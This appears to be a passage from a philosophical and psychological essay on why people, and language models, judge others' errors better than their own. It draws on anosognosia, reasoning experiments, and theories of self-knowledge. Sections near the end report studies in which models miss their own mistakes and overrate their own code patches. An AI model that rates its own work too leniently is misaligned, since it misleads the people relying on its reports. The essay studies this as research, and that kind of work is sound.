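Someone who checks her work with the same evidence that misled her the first time is likely to be misled again. Fleming and Daw (2017) formalized this in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. In their model, a person makes a choice from one sample of evidence, then infers whether it was right from the choice itself and a second sample. The samples can range from independent to identical. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, writes the person's confidence as *p*(*d* = *a* | *z*, *a*), the probability that her action *a* matches the true state of the world *d*, given the action and the evidence *z*.

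Suppose a woman has to say whether a signal is +1 or −1, and the two are equally likely. She observes the signal plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. She answers "+1" if the observation is above zero and "−1" if it is below, so she is right 84.1 percent of the time. She then makes a second, equally noisy observation, *x*.

Say she answered "+1". If the noise in the second observation is independent of the noise in the first, the odds that she was right are:

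odds = (0.841 ÷ 0.159) × *e*^(2*x*)

The part in brackets reflects her general reliability, since she answers "+1" in 84.1 percent of cases when the signal is +1 and in 15.9 percent when it is −1. The other part is the height of a bell curve centred on +1 at the point *x*, divided by the height of one centred on −1. She should conclude that she made a mistake when the odds fall below 1, which happens when:

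*x* < −½ × ln(0.841 ÷ 0.159) = −0.834

If she was wrong, the signal was −1 and her second observation comes from the bell curve centred on −1. It will fall below −0.834, and she will catch her error, about 57 percent of the time. If she was right, it will fall below −0.834 only about 3 percent of the time, so she will raise few false alarms.

Now suppose the second observation is identical to the first. She answered "+1" because the observation was above zero, and an observation above zero always favours +1. An observation of 0.1 makes it only 55 percent likely that she was right, so she may be unsure, but she will never conclude that she was wrong, and so she catches none of her errors. If the noise in the two observations has a correlation of 0.5, and she allows for this, she catches about 34 percent of them.

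The calculation is the same no matter whose choice is being judged. A colleague who makes his own independent observation and uses the same formula will catch 57 percent of the errors that the woman cannot see. A single method of judging can therefore produce a third-person advantage even when it works perfectly.

Visual illusions provide some of the best evidence that this happens. Fleming reports that when an illusion biases people's choices, it often biases their confidence too, so they feel sure of the answer it led them to. By contrast, in an experiment in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, showing them stronger evidence after they had chosen made their confidence a better guide to whether they had been right. People also seem to have some independent evidence without being shown anything more. When someone presses the wrong button in a task that requires quick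 responses, electrodes on the scalp detect a distinctive response to the error about a tenth of a second later, before any feedback.

Correlated evidence may also partly explain why language models missed most of their own uncorrected mistakes even when Tsui presented those mistakes as a user's. But it cannot explain why models miss a planted mistake in their own turn and catch it in the user's, because the wording is identical and the models didn't make the mistake in either case.

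This suggests how to tell correlated evidence from the other explanations. Labeling the work as someone else's shouldn't help a person whose evidence is correlated with her error, because her evidence stays the same. New evidence should help, even if she still believes the work is hers. An outsider who shares her misconception should miss the error too.

### A check that never starts

Perhaps people are able to find their own mistakes but don't look for them. If so, this is an activation failure, and people should find the mistakes once they think someone else made them. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* with a version of the choice-blindness trick.

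The researchers gave 237 people five short logic problems online, each with an unstated premise. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote an argument for it. They then saw the problems again, with their earlier answer and the answer and argument of "another participant", and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented the participant's real answer and argument as someone else's, and attributed to her an answer she had not given. This substituted answer was correct if she had been wrong, and was the most common mistake if she had been right.

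When the researchers explained the trick at the end, 53 percent said they had noticed it, though only about a third of these could say which problem it was. Among those who had not noticed, 56 percent had rejected their own argument, including 66 percent of those who had argued for a wrong answer and 41 percent of those who had argued for the right one. The share of this group with the right answer to that problem rose from 41 to 62 percent.

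They might have done better only because they were seeing the problem for a second time. Another experiment tested this by having 174 people give a quick answer first and write their argument when they saw the problem again. Few people changed their answer when they had to defend it, and they did so about as often when it was right (13 percent) as when it was wrong (17 percent). They began to tell good arguments from bad only when their own arguments were presented as someone else's. Those who didn't notice that the arguments were their own rejected 69 percent of the ones for wrong answers and 43 percent of the ones for right answers.

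These people had become more sensitive to errors, but they had also changed their criterion, since they rejected more than four in ten of their good arguments. Trouche and colleagues suggest that arguing lazily can be sensible in conversation. A speaker who starts with a weak argument saves effort, and can improve the argument if the listener objects. The listener has more reason to be careful, because a bad argument might mislead him.

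The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of a self-specific blind spot. Participants thought that the argument was someone else's and also that they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues say that people are lax about any argument whose conclusion they accept, whoever wrote it, so disagreement may have prompted participants to check the argument. The swap also gave the right answer to everyone who had been wrong, and some of them may have recognised it as better without finding the flaw in their old argument. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that people who missed the swap may not have been paying much attention. Participants who had solved the problem were more likely to notice the swap (64 percent against 41 percent in the first experiment), so the results come disproportionately from people who had got it wrong.

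If the only problem is that the check never starts, a reminder to look again should be enough, without new evidence or a new label. This explanation fits Tsui's results on planted mistakes in language models well, since adding the word "Wait" removed most of the blind spot. It does not fit the results of Khullar and colleagues, whose models overrated their own bad patches even when the researchers asked about them directly.

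Patients with anosognosia fail the test even more clearly. Doctors ask them about their paralyzed arm, tell them to lift it, and point out that it hasn't moved. Langer and Bogousslavsky report that clinicians once expected such demonstrations to change patients' minds, but found that patients kept their belief and gave more elaborate excuses. Something must be wrong with the check or with the evidence it uses.

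### An outdated self-image

A patient may notice her failures as they happen and then forget them. Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020) review this explanation of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*. The disease damages the ability to form new memories, but general knowledge about one's earlier life survives for longer. A woman who was good with names at 60 may still believe at 75 that she is, because she cannot add the evidence of recent years to what she knows about herself. The "petrified self" is a metaphor for this stable but outdated self-image. Lenzoni and colleagues stress that it does not mean that people with dementia cannot change.

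In the most telling study, people with Alzheimer's disease estimated their performance more accurately after a memory test than before it, but an hour later their estimates were as poor as before the test. They had evidently noticed how they were doing and then forgotten. In another study, memory training improved patients' memory and their predictions about it, but they still overestimated themselves.

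This is a natural way for shared machinery to go wrong about one person. The patient has no old beliefs about a stranger in a vignette, so she judges him on what she has just read. Her old beliefs about a healthy husband are still roughly true. Unlike the others, this explanation therefore predicts that she will also overrate an old friend whose memory has declined as much as her own, even after watching the friend struggle an hour earlier.

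Forgetting is probably not the only problem, though. Some studies have found that people with Alzheimer's disease are poor at judging individual answers even while taking a test. Brain imaging links their unawareness to the frontal lobes, and to weak connections between those lobes and the regions that support memory. Lenzoni and colleagues therefore treat anosognosia caused by memory loss as one type among several, but think it is the main type in this disease.

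For paralysis, an outdated self-image explains how the error begins better than why it persists. Vocat and colleagues note that in Marcel's study, before trying to act, patients with anosognosia overestimated what they could do, apparently because they were relying on what they could do before the stroke. After trying, patients with damage to the left half of the brain usually corrected themselves, but those with damage to the right half did not do so enough, even though they had only just failed.

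Healthy people can also ignore their own history, even when they remember it well. Pronin describes research in which students predicted when they would finish work such as a thesis. They were too optimistic about themselves and more accurate about other students, because they thought about their good intentions rather than how long such work had taken them before. Their predictions improved when the researchers told them to consider their past behaviour. These students only had to use information they already had, whereas an Alzheimer's patient may need someone to keep supplying it.

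### Denial as a defence

Patients may also deny their paralysis because they find the truth unbearable. In the 1950s Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued that people who deny their paralysis tend to be perfectionists who have always regarded illness as weakness. According to Langer and Bogousslavsky, such theories dominated the field for over three decades.

Some evidence supports the view that anosognosia is motivated denial. People also deny having heart disease and cancer, which don't damage the brain's systems for movement, so denial doesn't require a neurological fault. Some experiments suggest that patients with anosognosia know at some level that they are paralysed and try not to attend to it. The patient who admitted that her arm wasn't moving after Ramachandran gave her a fake anaesthetic could blame the anaesthetic, so she didn't have to admit that she was paralysed. Some stroke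 patients who overestimate their abilities also report a better quality of life.

As a full explanation, though, defensive denial faces strong objections:

- People paralysed by damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord almost never deny it, although they have as much reason to be distressed.
- Anosognosia is much more common after damage to the right half of the brain than the left, and a wish to avoid bad news should not depend on the side.
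- The same patient may deny one disability and admit another, or deny the paralysis of one limb only.
- Stimulating the balance organs of the inner ear can make a patient aware of her paralysis for a short time. It is hard to see why this would make the truth easier to bear.
- Several studies have looked for a typical personality among these patients and found none. Vocat and colleagues found no link with optimism or mood either.

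Patients with anosognosia are also about as likely to be depressed as other stroke patients, which is odd if denial protects them. A defender could reply that the protection is only partial or temporary. Denial of a heart attack does seem to help people in the first days and harm them later. This reply is reasonable, but it does not answer the other objections. A wish not to know may strengthen a false belief or determine how a patient talks about it, but in most cases it probably does not create the belief.

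In healthy people, motivation is harder to rule out. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024) reports that people found more bias in decisions they believed an algorithm had made, and were more willing to correct it. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* explains that this happened even when the decisions were the participants' own ratings, falsely labelled as an algorithm's. Criticising an algorithm didn't threaten participants' pride, so pride could explain the result. But they also had no access to an algorithm's intentions and had to judge by behaviour, which Pronin would emphasise.

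Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions than in their own even when they could earn a cash bonus by matching the judgement of someone else who had seen the same decisions. This makes it less likely that they were merely saying what sounded good. But they were more likely to see the influence of race in an algorithm's decisions than in their own, and no more likely to see the influence of considerations that are easy to defend. Pride explains that difference rather well. Another possible explanation is that people remember using a respectable reason but don't remember being swayed by race.

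Real differences in bias don't fully explain the bias blind spot, either. If they did, people who claim to be less biased than others would usually be right. Mandel and colleagues tested people for six biases and found that a larger blind spot went with less actual bias for only one of them, the halo effect, in which a good impression of one of someone's qualities improves one's opinion of their other qualities.

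If a blind spot is motivated, it should be larger when the truth is more painful. People should admit a failing more readily if a researcher makes it less shameful while keeping the evidence the same, and they should have no blind spot for a painless failing. Leniency alone doesn't show a motive. The language models that Chae and colleagues tested judged work more leniently when it was labelled as their own, but nothing in the experiment shows that they wanted to think well of themselves.

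### Two faults together

None of these explanations covers every patient. Many people with poor information about a paralysed arm still work out that it can't move, and many people with poor judgement have no false beliefs about their bodies. Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart, in *Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions*, therefore propose that anosognosia for paralysis, like other delusions caused by brain damage, requires two faults. One explains why the false idea occurs to the patient, and the other why she doesn't reject it.

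In this case, the false idea comes from an abnormal experience of the arm. The patient may get no signal that a movement has failed, or she may feel a movement that didn't happen. A healthy person in her position would notice the arm lying on the blanket, listen to the doctor and conclude that the feeling was wrong. The patient has a second, cognitive impairment that prevents her from checking the belief this way.

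On this theory, a general fault could affect only a patient's judgments about herself. Her ability to check any of her beliefs may be impaired, but the impairment does harm only where she has a false belief to check. She has one about her own arm but not about the arm of the man in the next bed, so she judges him correctly without needing to check anything. If her checking is worse still, or if something also distorts what she sees, she may misjudge him too. This could explain the seven patients in Moro's study who misjudged another patient as well as themselves.

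Some theorists think that a sufficiently strange experience is enough to produce a delusion. But some people lose all feeling in a paralysed arm and still know that it is paralysed, which is a problem for that view, at least if the strange experience is the loss of feeling. A defender could reply that these people lack some further abnormality, such as an illusion of movement, and that anyone who had it would develop the delusion.

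Vocat and colleagues' results fit the idea that several faults combine to produce anosognosia, but they do not prove the two-factor theory. Patients who had both lost their sense of position and neglected the left side of space were more likely to have anosognosia than patients with only one of these problems or neither. But both problems affect the information a patient receives, so the combination could just make the experience more misleading. Disorientation, which was more strongly linked to anosognosia after a week, looks more like a failure of checking. Anosognosia that lasted a week was also associated with more widespread damage, including damage to parts of the brain involved in memory and emotion.

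The second fault is the weak point because theorists disagree about what it is. In Vocat and colleagues' patients, anosognosia also had no significant relation to performance on standard tests of frontal-lobe function, where one might expect the second fault to show up. A direct test would need patients who have the same abnormal experience but differ in how well they check beliefs. Those who check well should say that the arm feels as if it is moving but that they know it isn't.

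The table compares the explanations by what each predicts would reduce the blind spot.

| Explanation | What should reduce the blind spot | Patients | Healthy people | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different information | Judging oneself from the evidence one uses for others | Fits paralysis in part, but seeing the still arm often doesn't help | Fits in part; people give their own behaviour little weight (Pronin) | Poor fit for planted mistakes, which are the same words in either turn |
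| Correlated evidence | New, independent evidence; a new label should not help | Little direct evidence | Fits errors caused by illusions (Fleming) | Fits many mistakes that models really make, but not planted ones |
| Checking that is not started | A reminder to check | Poor fit; patients deny paralysis even when examiners demonstrate it | Fits well, though disagreement may be what starts the check (Trouche and colleagues) | Fits planted mistakes well, but not lenient ratings of a model's own patches |
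| Outdated self-image | Keeping recent failures in memory | Fits Alzheimer's disease well and paralysis in part | Fits in part; people remember their record but neglect it | Poor fit; the mistake is still in the conversation |
| Motivation | Making the failing less painful to admit | May contribute, but fails as a full explanation of paralysis denial | Plausible, and hard to separate from different information | Leniency exists, but there is no evidence of a motive |
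| Two faults together | Correcting the abnormal experience or restoring the ability to check it | Best overall fit for paralysis, though the second fault is poorly defined | Not designed for them | Not designed for them |

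## Does a third-person advantage favour self-interpretation over privileged access?

Someone who thinks that people know themselves only by interpretation might use the third-person advantage in an argument like this:

1. If people knew a certain kind of fact about themselves by direct access, they would judge it at least as well in their own case as in other people's.
2. People sometimes judge such a fact worse in their own case.
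3. So in those cases they do not know it by direct access.

The argument for self-interpretation also needs the premise that if people do not know such facts directly, they must work them out with the abilities they use to understand others.

The second premise is true, because it requires only that some cases exist, and they do. A minority of patients with anosognosia judge another person's paralysis better than their own, and many language models correct a mistake in a user's message but not the same mistake in their own output. The first premise is more doubtful, and it is unclear whether these cases concern the right kind of fact.

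### Direct access can be unreliable

As Byrne points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, direct access need not be accurate. A dancer can feel the position of his foot without looking, but his teacher, who can see that it is turned in, may judge its position more accurately.

Carruthers relies on a similar premise about confabulation. As Peters (2014) reports in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes*, the premise is that if people knew their attitudes directly, they would never unknowingly invent attitudes to explain their behaviour. This premise has the same weakness.

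A defender of the argument could weaken the first premise to say that direct access would usually make people better judges of themselves. This is plausible. Rimkevičius (2019), in *The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will*, points out that believers in an inner monitor generally suppose that it evolved to make self-knowledge more reliable and self-control easier. It would be strange for such a monitor to evolve if it did worse than an onlooker. But with the weaker premise, the argument no longer proves its conclusion. Its strength depends on how much more likely a third-person advantage is if self-knowledge is self-interpretation than if it is privileged access.

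### Errors about arms and errors about minds

Defenders of privileged access claim it only for mental states such as beliefs, intentions and sensations, so they can accept that a patient is wrong about whether her arm is paralysed or that a student is wrong about a sum. The argument threatens their view only if someone misjudges his own mental state and would judge the same state better in somebody else.

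One candidate is the patient's belief that she has just raised her arm, which implies both that the arm went up and that she tried to raise it. If patients intend the movement and mistake the predicted movement for a real one, she is right that she tried and wrong only about the arm. If Heilman is right that they no longer form the intention, she is wrong about her own trying, which people are supposed to know directly. The patient whose chest muscles stayed slack may be an example, although the command could also have been lost on its way to the muscles. But in the experiments on other people's paralysis, patients judged what the other person could do or was doing, not whether he was trying, so the results don't show that patients judge trying better in others.

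A person's confidence in an answer is a weaker candidate. A quiz contestant who says he is 90 percent sure, and is right half the time, has misjudged his answers, but he may have reported his confidence accurately. To show that he was wrong about his confidence, a researcher would need some other sign of it, such as his refusing a bet that a confident person would take.

The patients with split awareness, who overrated their own ability to do two-handed tasks but not the examiner's, come closer to supporting self-interpretation. If such a patient believes that she is paralysed and sincerely denies believing it, she is wrong about her own belief, and a question about someone else has revealed it. But defenders of privileged access can reply that their view doesn't cover such beliefs. Peters (2014) says in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* that both sides already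 agree that people know their repressed beliefs only by interpretation, and that the dispute is about conscious judgements and decisions. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, likewise defends first-person access only for attitudes that respond to a person's judgement, which excludes a belief that persists whatever the patient concludes about her arm.

The clearest errors about current intentions come from patients who have had the connections between their brain hemispheres cut to treat epilepsy. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga flashed the word "walk" to the right hemisphere of a patient called Joe, who got up and left. Asked why, Joe said he was going to the house for a Coke. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had no information about the instruction, so it produced a sensible guess. An onlooker who knew about the instruction would have explained his behaviour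 better than he did. This is a third-person advantage about an intention, but it depends on information that Joe's left hemisphere lacked. The surgery would also have cut off any inner monitor in the left hemisphere from an intention formed in the right.

Experiments with healthy people avoid this problem but have others. In *Self-Knowledge*, Roche (2013) describes a study by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley in which a participant and a secret accomplice together moved a computer cursor over pictures of objects while the participant heard words through headphones. On some trials the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on an object named in the headphones. When the word came just before the stop, participants tended to say they had intended the stop, and they claimed more intention the shorter the gap. They did not claim to have intended it if the word came a second after the stop. They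 seem to have inferred their intentions from the timing.

Carruthers also relies on an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the brain influenced which index finger people lifted. He writes that participants claimed to have decided to lift that finger, but Peters found no such claim in the original paper, which reports only that 80 percent of them were unaware that the stimulation had affected their responses. The stimulation might also have caused a real urge to lift that finger. In another study, weak electrical stimulation of a nearby area made patients want to move a particular part of the body, and stronger stimulation made that part move. Rimkevičius, who defends Carruthers's theory, accepts that the cursor and finger studies may have too many methodological problems to support strong conclusions.

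Even if these experiments were flawless, they would support self-interpretation because people misreported their own intentions. It makes little difference whether the same people would have judged somebody else's intentions better.

### What each account predicts

Self-interpretation does not by itself predict a third-person advantage. If people judge themselves and others with the same faculty, and have inner speech, images and feelings as extra evidence about themselves, they should judge themselves at least as well as they judge others. Ryle and Carruthers can reply that the extra evidence sometimes misleads. This makes a third-person advantage possible, but the theory must also specify when the evidence misleads to predict one.

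The obvious assumption about paralysis is that the patient receives false signals of movement. These signals would explain her error just as well if she had an inner monitor, because they would make her believe that her arm was moving and the monitor would correctly report that belief.

Nichols and Stich might seem better placed. Because they think the monitor is separate from mindreading, they expect that some people have a deficit in detecting their own mental states and none in detecting other people's. A third-person advantage would then favour the inner monitor. But Roche argues that such a deficit would be very hard to notice, because a person with a broken monitor could fall back on mindreading:

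- Mindreading is fairly reliable, and she would have plenty of evidence about herself.
- Other people would rarely correct her, since they usually defer to what a person says about her own mind.
- Her guesses might not feel like guesses. Gazzaniga's team sometimes stopped to remind Joe that his operation could make his left hand point at things for reasons he would find hard to explain. He agreed, and on the next trials went back to inventing reasons.
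- Even without any relevant behaviour to go on, she could guess plausibly from memory. If she had an important presentation the next day, she might say that she was worrying about it.

Roche uses these points against Mark Engelbert and Carruthers, who argued in 2010 that if an inner monitor existed, damage to it should leave some people able to report their beliefs but not their desires. They found no such people, but Roche replies that mindreading would hide the damage. If it would, a broken monitor is a poor explanation of anosognosia, because someone who insists that her limp arm is moving seems normal only to herself.

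Nichols and Stich thought they had found the deficit they predicted in some people with schizophrenia, who feel that an outside force controls their movements or puts thoughts into their heads. They suggested that these patients cannot detect their own intentions, although they understand other people normally. Roche gives two reasons for doubt. A review of many studies found that people with schizophrenia are substantially impaired at mindreading, and the studies that seemed to show otherwise for this group were tiny, with seven patients in one and a single patient in another. Later research also suggests that the patients' movements surprise them because they fail to predict the consequences, which would not require any damage to an inner monitor.

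Goldman's version of the inner monitor predicts instead that damage to the monitor should make people somewhat worse at judging others too. He thinks people understand someone else partly by imagining themselves in that person's position and letting their own mind produce a decision, which the monitor then detects.

On the transparency view, a woman with a paralysed arm works out whether she believes it is moving by considering the arm. She wrongly concludes that it is moving, but she is right that she believes it is. Byrne therefore does not need to explain a third-person advantage about paralysis, because her mistake is not a failure of the kind of self-knowledge he is discussing.

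Moran would add that taking an outsider's view of oneself is a different activity from making up one's mind. Parrott, who builds on Moran's work, gives the example of noticing that he checks his locks unusually often and walks home fast, glancing over his shoulder. This behaviour is good evidence that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe, but not that it is unsafe. When he attributes the belief to himself in the ordinary way, he takes it to be based on reasons to think the neighbourhood is unsafe. By the same reasoning, a patient who says that the physiotherapist would think her arm was paralysed has not yet made up her own mind about whether it is.

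| Account | What it predicts if nothing has gone wrong | How it could explain a third-person advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interpretation (Ryle, Carruthers) | People judge themselves as well as others, or better | Evidence about oneself is misleading, or people neglect it |
| Separate inner monitor (Nichols and Stich) | People judge their own current mental states better | The monitor is damaged, though mindreading would hide much of this |
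| Inner monitor that also helps with others (Goldman) | People judge their own current mental states better | Damage affects judgements of oneself more than judgements of others |
| Transparency (Byrne, Moran) | People are usually right about what they believe, even when the belief is false | An error about the world needs no special explanation |

### How much should the pattern change anyone's mind?

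Suppose that someone considers self-interpretation and an inner monitor equally likely, and ignores the other theories. Suppose also that the probability of finding a third-person advantage is 0.5 if self-interpretation is true and 0.4 if there is an inner monitor. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the fact that both theories can explain the pattern and neither clearly predicts it. After learning that the pattern exists, the person should give self-interpretation a probability of:

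0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.56

So she should move from 50 percent to about 56 percent. Anyone who thinks the numbers should be reversed would move to 44 percent. Only the ratio between the numbers matters, and here it is 1.25. She would need ten independent findings of this strength to reach 90 percent. Ten more patients with the same contrast would not count as ten independent findings, because they would make her surer that the contrast exists but add little evidence about its cause.

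Improvement after a change of perspective is hardly better evidence. Carruthers could say that a question about the physiotherapist directs the patient's mindreading faculty to better evidence, such as what the staff have told her. Someone who believes in two methods could say that the question makes her use mindreading instead of the method that is failing. Both explanations are natural, and if the patient has only become more willing to admit a disability, the improvement favours neither.

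A deficit in judging both oneself and others could better distinguish self-interpretation from a separate self-monitor. Damage to a single faculty should affect both kinds of judgement, while damage to a separate monitor should affect only judgements of oneself. If the probability of a deficit in both were 0.6 under self-interpretation and 0.3 under a separate monitor, finding one would raise the probability of self-interpretation from 50 to 67 percent. However, a large stroke can easily damage two separate systems at once. If that possibility raises the 0.3 to 0.5, the probability of self-interpretation rises only to 55 percent. Goldman would also expect damage to the monitor to have some effect on judgements of others. Still, the patients who best support Carruthers may be those who misjudge both themselves and others, and they have no third-person advantage.

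Research on autism applies this test to mental states instead of paralysis. Rimkevičius describes a study by Carruthers and colleagues in which, among both autistic and non-autistic people, those who did worse on mindreading tasks also did worse on tasks that required explicit judgements about their own mental states. Performance on implicit tasks, which people may be able to do without thinking about their own minds as such, was unrelated to mindreading and unimpaired in autism. These results support self-interpretation more directly than anosognosia does, because there would be no reason to expect the link if people used a separate mechanism to monitor their own minds. But mindreading and explicit self-judgement tasks may also both depend on some other ability, such as language, which could produce the same correlation.

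Theories with two methods are harder to test because they can attribute accurate reports to the monitor and confabulated ones to mindreading. Until their defenders say when people use each method, neither kind of report gives these theories much support.

### One patient, two disobedient hands

The most interesting clinical case against Carruthers concerns a man who disowned the actions of one hand and accepted those of the other. It does not involve a third-person advantage.

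People with anarchic hand syndrome have a hand that carries out complicated actions they do not intend. Peters quotes a report of a woman at dinner whose left hand put leftover fish bones into her mouth and later grabbed the ice cream her brother was licking. She was dismayed and begged it to stop embarrassing her. These patients know the hand is theirs but deny that they meant to do what it did. People with utilization behaviour also act inappropriately in response to objects around them. One might start brushing his teeth in a doctor's office because a toothbrush is in front of him. But these patients see nothing odd in what they have done.

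If people learn their intentions by interpreting their behaviour, why do these two groups interpret such similar behaviour so differently? Peters first suggests, on Carruthers's behalf, that the mindreading faculty might work in patients with an anarchic hand, who notice that the hand's actions don't fit with the rest of what they do, but be damaged in patients with utilization behaviour. This has some support, since utilization behaviour can follow damage to a brain area important for mindreading, and the patients explain themselves in oddly impersonal terms, such as "I thought this was the thing to do".

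But the psychologist Anthony Marcel described a patient who had an anarchic left hand and utilization behaviour in his right hand. The anarchic hand troubled him, but the utilization behaviour did not. On the explanation just given, his mindreading faculty would have to be working and damaged at the same time. Peters concludes that mindreading cannot be the only way people know their intentions.

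Carruthers could try to attribute the difference to a fault in the system that compares expected movements with actual ones, as he does for the feeling of outside control in schizophrenia. Peters anticipates this reply and doubts it, because patients with either hand disorder don't usually think that someone else is causing their movements. He allows that another explanation of this kind might succeed.

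Rimkevičius concedes that the case is difficult but replies that it is just as difficult for Carruthers's rivals. A broken inner monitor should cause trouble with both hands and a working one with neither. If mindreading takes over when the monitor fails, it should do so for both hands. He also warns against drawing conclusions from a single patient.

The first of these replies is reasonable, but showing that everyone faces the problem doesn't solve it for Carruthers. He could also reply that a working faculty could give different answers about the two hands if it received a sign from the left hand, but not the right, that something was wrong. Peters would object that a working faculty should still detect how strange the right hand's actions were. But Carruthers thinks that people generally accept the first interpretation of their own behaviour, and if so, the patient might not have looked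 for a better one. Also, the evidence that utilization behaviour involves poor mindreading comes from other patients, and this man may have been different.

The case also shows that a person's unawareness of a deficit can be limited to one part of the body. This patient was aware of the problem with one hand but unaware of the problem with the other, just as some patients deny the paralysis of only one limb. A general defect in self-knowledge would not explain this difference between his hands.

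### Could a rational person be blind to his own beliefs?

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that a rational person could not be blind to his own beliefs. His argument concerns what is possible, so he does not need any patients. He imagined a man called George who is as rational as anyone and understands what beliefs are, but can learn about his own beliefs only in the way he learns about other people's. Shoemaker called this condition self-blindness. His argument that it is impossible, as Parrott presents it, goes roughly like this:

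1. Being rational, George will see that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", and he will avoid such statements.
2. Since he understands that to believe something is to take it to be true, he will say that he believes it is raining whenever he would say that it is raining.
3. He will therefore talk and act like everyone else, and nothing will reveal that he is self-blind.
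4. If nothing could reveal self-blindness, it is not a genuine possibility.
5. If a belief and one's awareness of it were entirely separate states, self-blindness would be possible. So they are not entirely separate.

Shoemaker meant this as an objection to the view that an inner monitor detects beliefs that could exist without it. He held that believing something and believing that one believes it are partly the same state. But the argument also bears on self-interpretation, because George's condition resembles the one that Carruthers thinks everyone is in. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote Shoemaker asking how we can be sure that self-blindness is not "the normal condition of mankind". He thought it better to conclude that self-blindness is impossible. Carruthers could answer that people are more or less like George with respect to their attitudes, except that they can also hear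 their own inner speech.

Other philosophers have rejected different steps. Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, denies that the absurdity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it" shows that rationality requires people to know their own beliefs. Some philosophers have instead explained the absurdity by what speakers convey when they assert something. *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) objects that Shoemaker conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness, since George might know what he believes without being able to introspect it.

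Parrott accepts that self-blindness is impossible but rejects the fifth step. Two states can be separate even if no rational person could have one without being able to have the other. Self-blindness may be impossible because of what it takes to be rational, rather than because of the nature of belief. This reply seems right, and it would let someone keep first-person access without accepting Shoemaker's theory of belief.

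Ideal reasoners may also tell us little about real ones. A contributor to The Brains Blog's *Book Symposium* (2021) makes this point about a related argument that ideally rational thinkers would know all their beliefs. The contributor thinks ordinary people always infer their beliefs from evidence, which can mislead them.

A commenter on the philosophy blog The Splintered Mind (2008) suggested that people who deny their illness and people with split brains might be real examples of self-blindness, but saw problems in interpreting both cases. A woman with anosognosia reasons badly about her arm but can say at once what she believes about it, whereas George is fully rational and has no first-person access to his beliefs. Her case is therefore no evidence against Shoemaker.

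### The same argument applied to language models

Language models provide a counterexample to the first premise. The models Tsui tested had equally good access to a planted mistake whether it was in their own turn or the user's, but they corrected it less often when it was in their own.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to a lack of self-correction in the training data, an explanation that has nothing to do with privileged access or self-interpretation. Extra training and the word "Wait" each removed much of the blind spot, but it would be odd to conclude that either gave the models a new way of knowing their own minds.

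The blind spot does not show that models interpret themselves, either. A model that treated its own words exactly as it treats a user's would correct mistakes in both equally often. The models that carried on after a mistake may have failed to examine what they had written at all, rather than interpreted themselves badly.

In Khullar and colleagues' study, models overrated patches they had written. This is a closer parallel to human self-judgement, because researchers asked the models directly about their own work. But whether a patch works is a fact about a program. A model could overrate its code and still correctly report how confident it is in that code, like the quiz contestant.

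Tests that compare a model with a trained outsider are more informative about privileged access, provided both receive the same evidence. Even then, the outsider may do better only because it knows more about the subject, as Qwen apparently did when it judged Llama's answers.

Developers can train away a model's blind spot for its own mistakes, so they could test whether the blind spot has anything to do with self-knowledge. They could measure how well the model predicts its own behaviour before and after training it to correct its mistakes, and have an outside model make the same predictions each time. If the model corrected far more of its mistakes but gained no advantage over the outside model, the blind spot was probably a habit of not checking.
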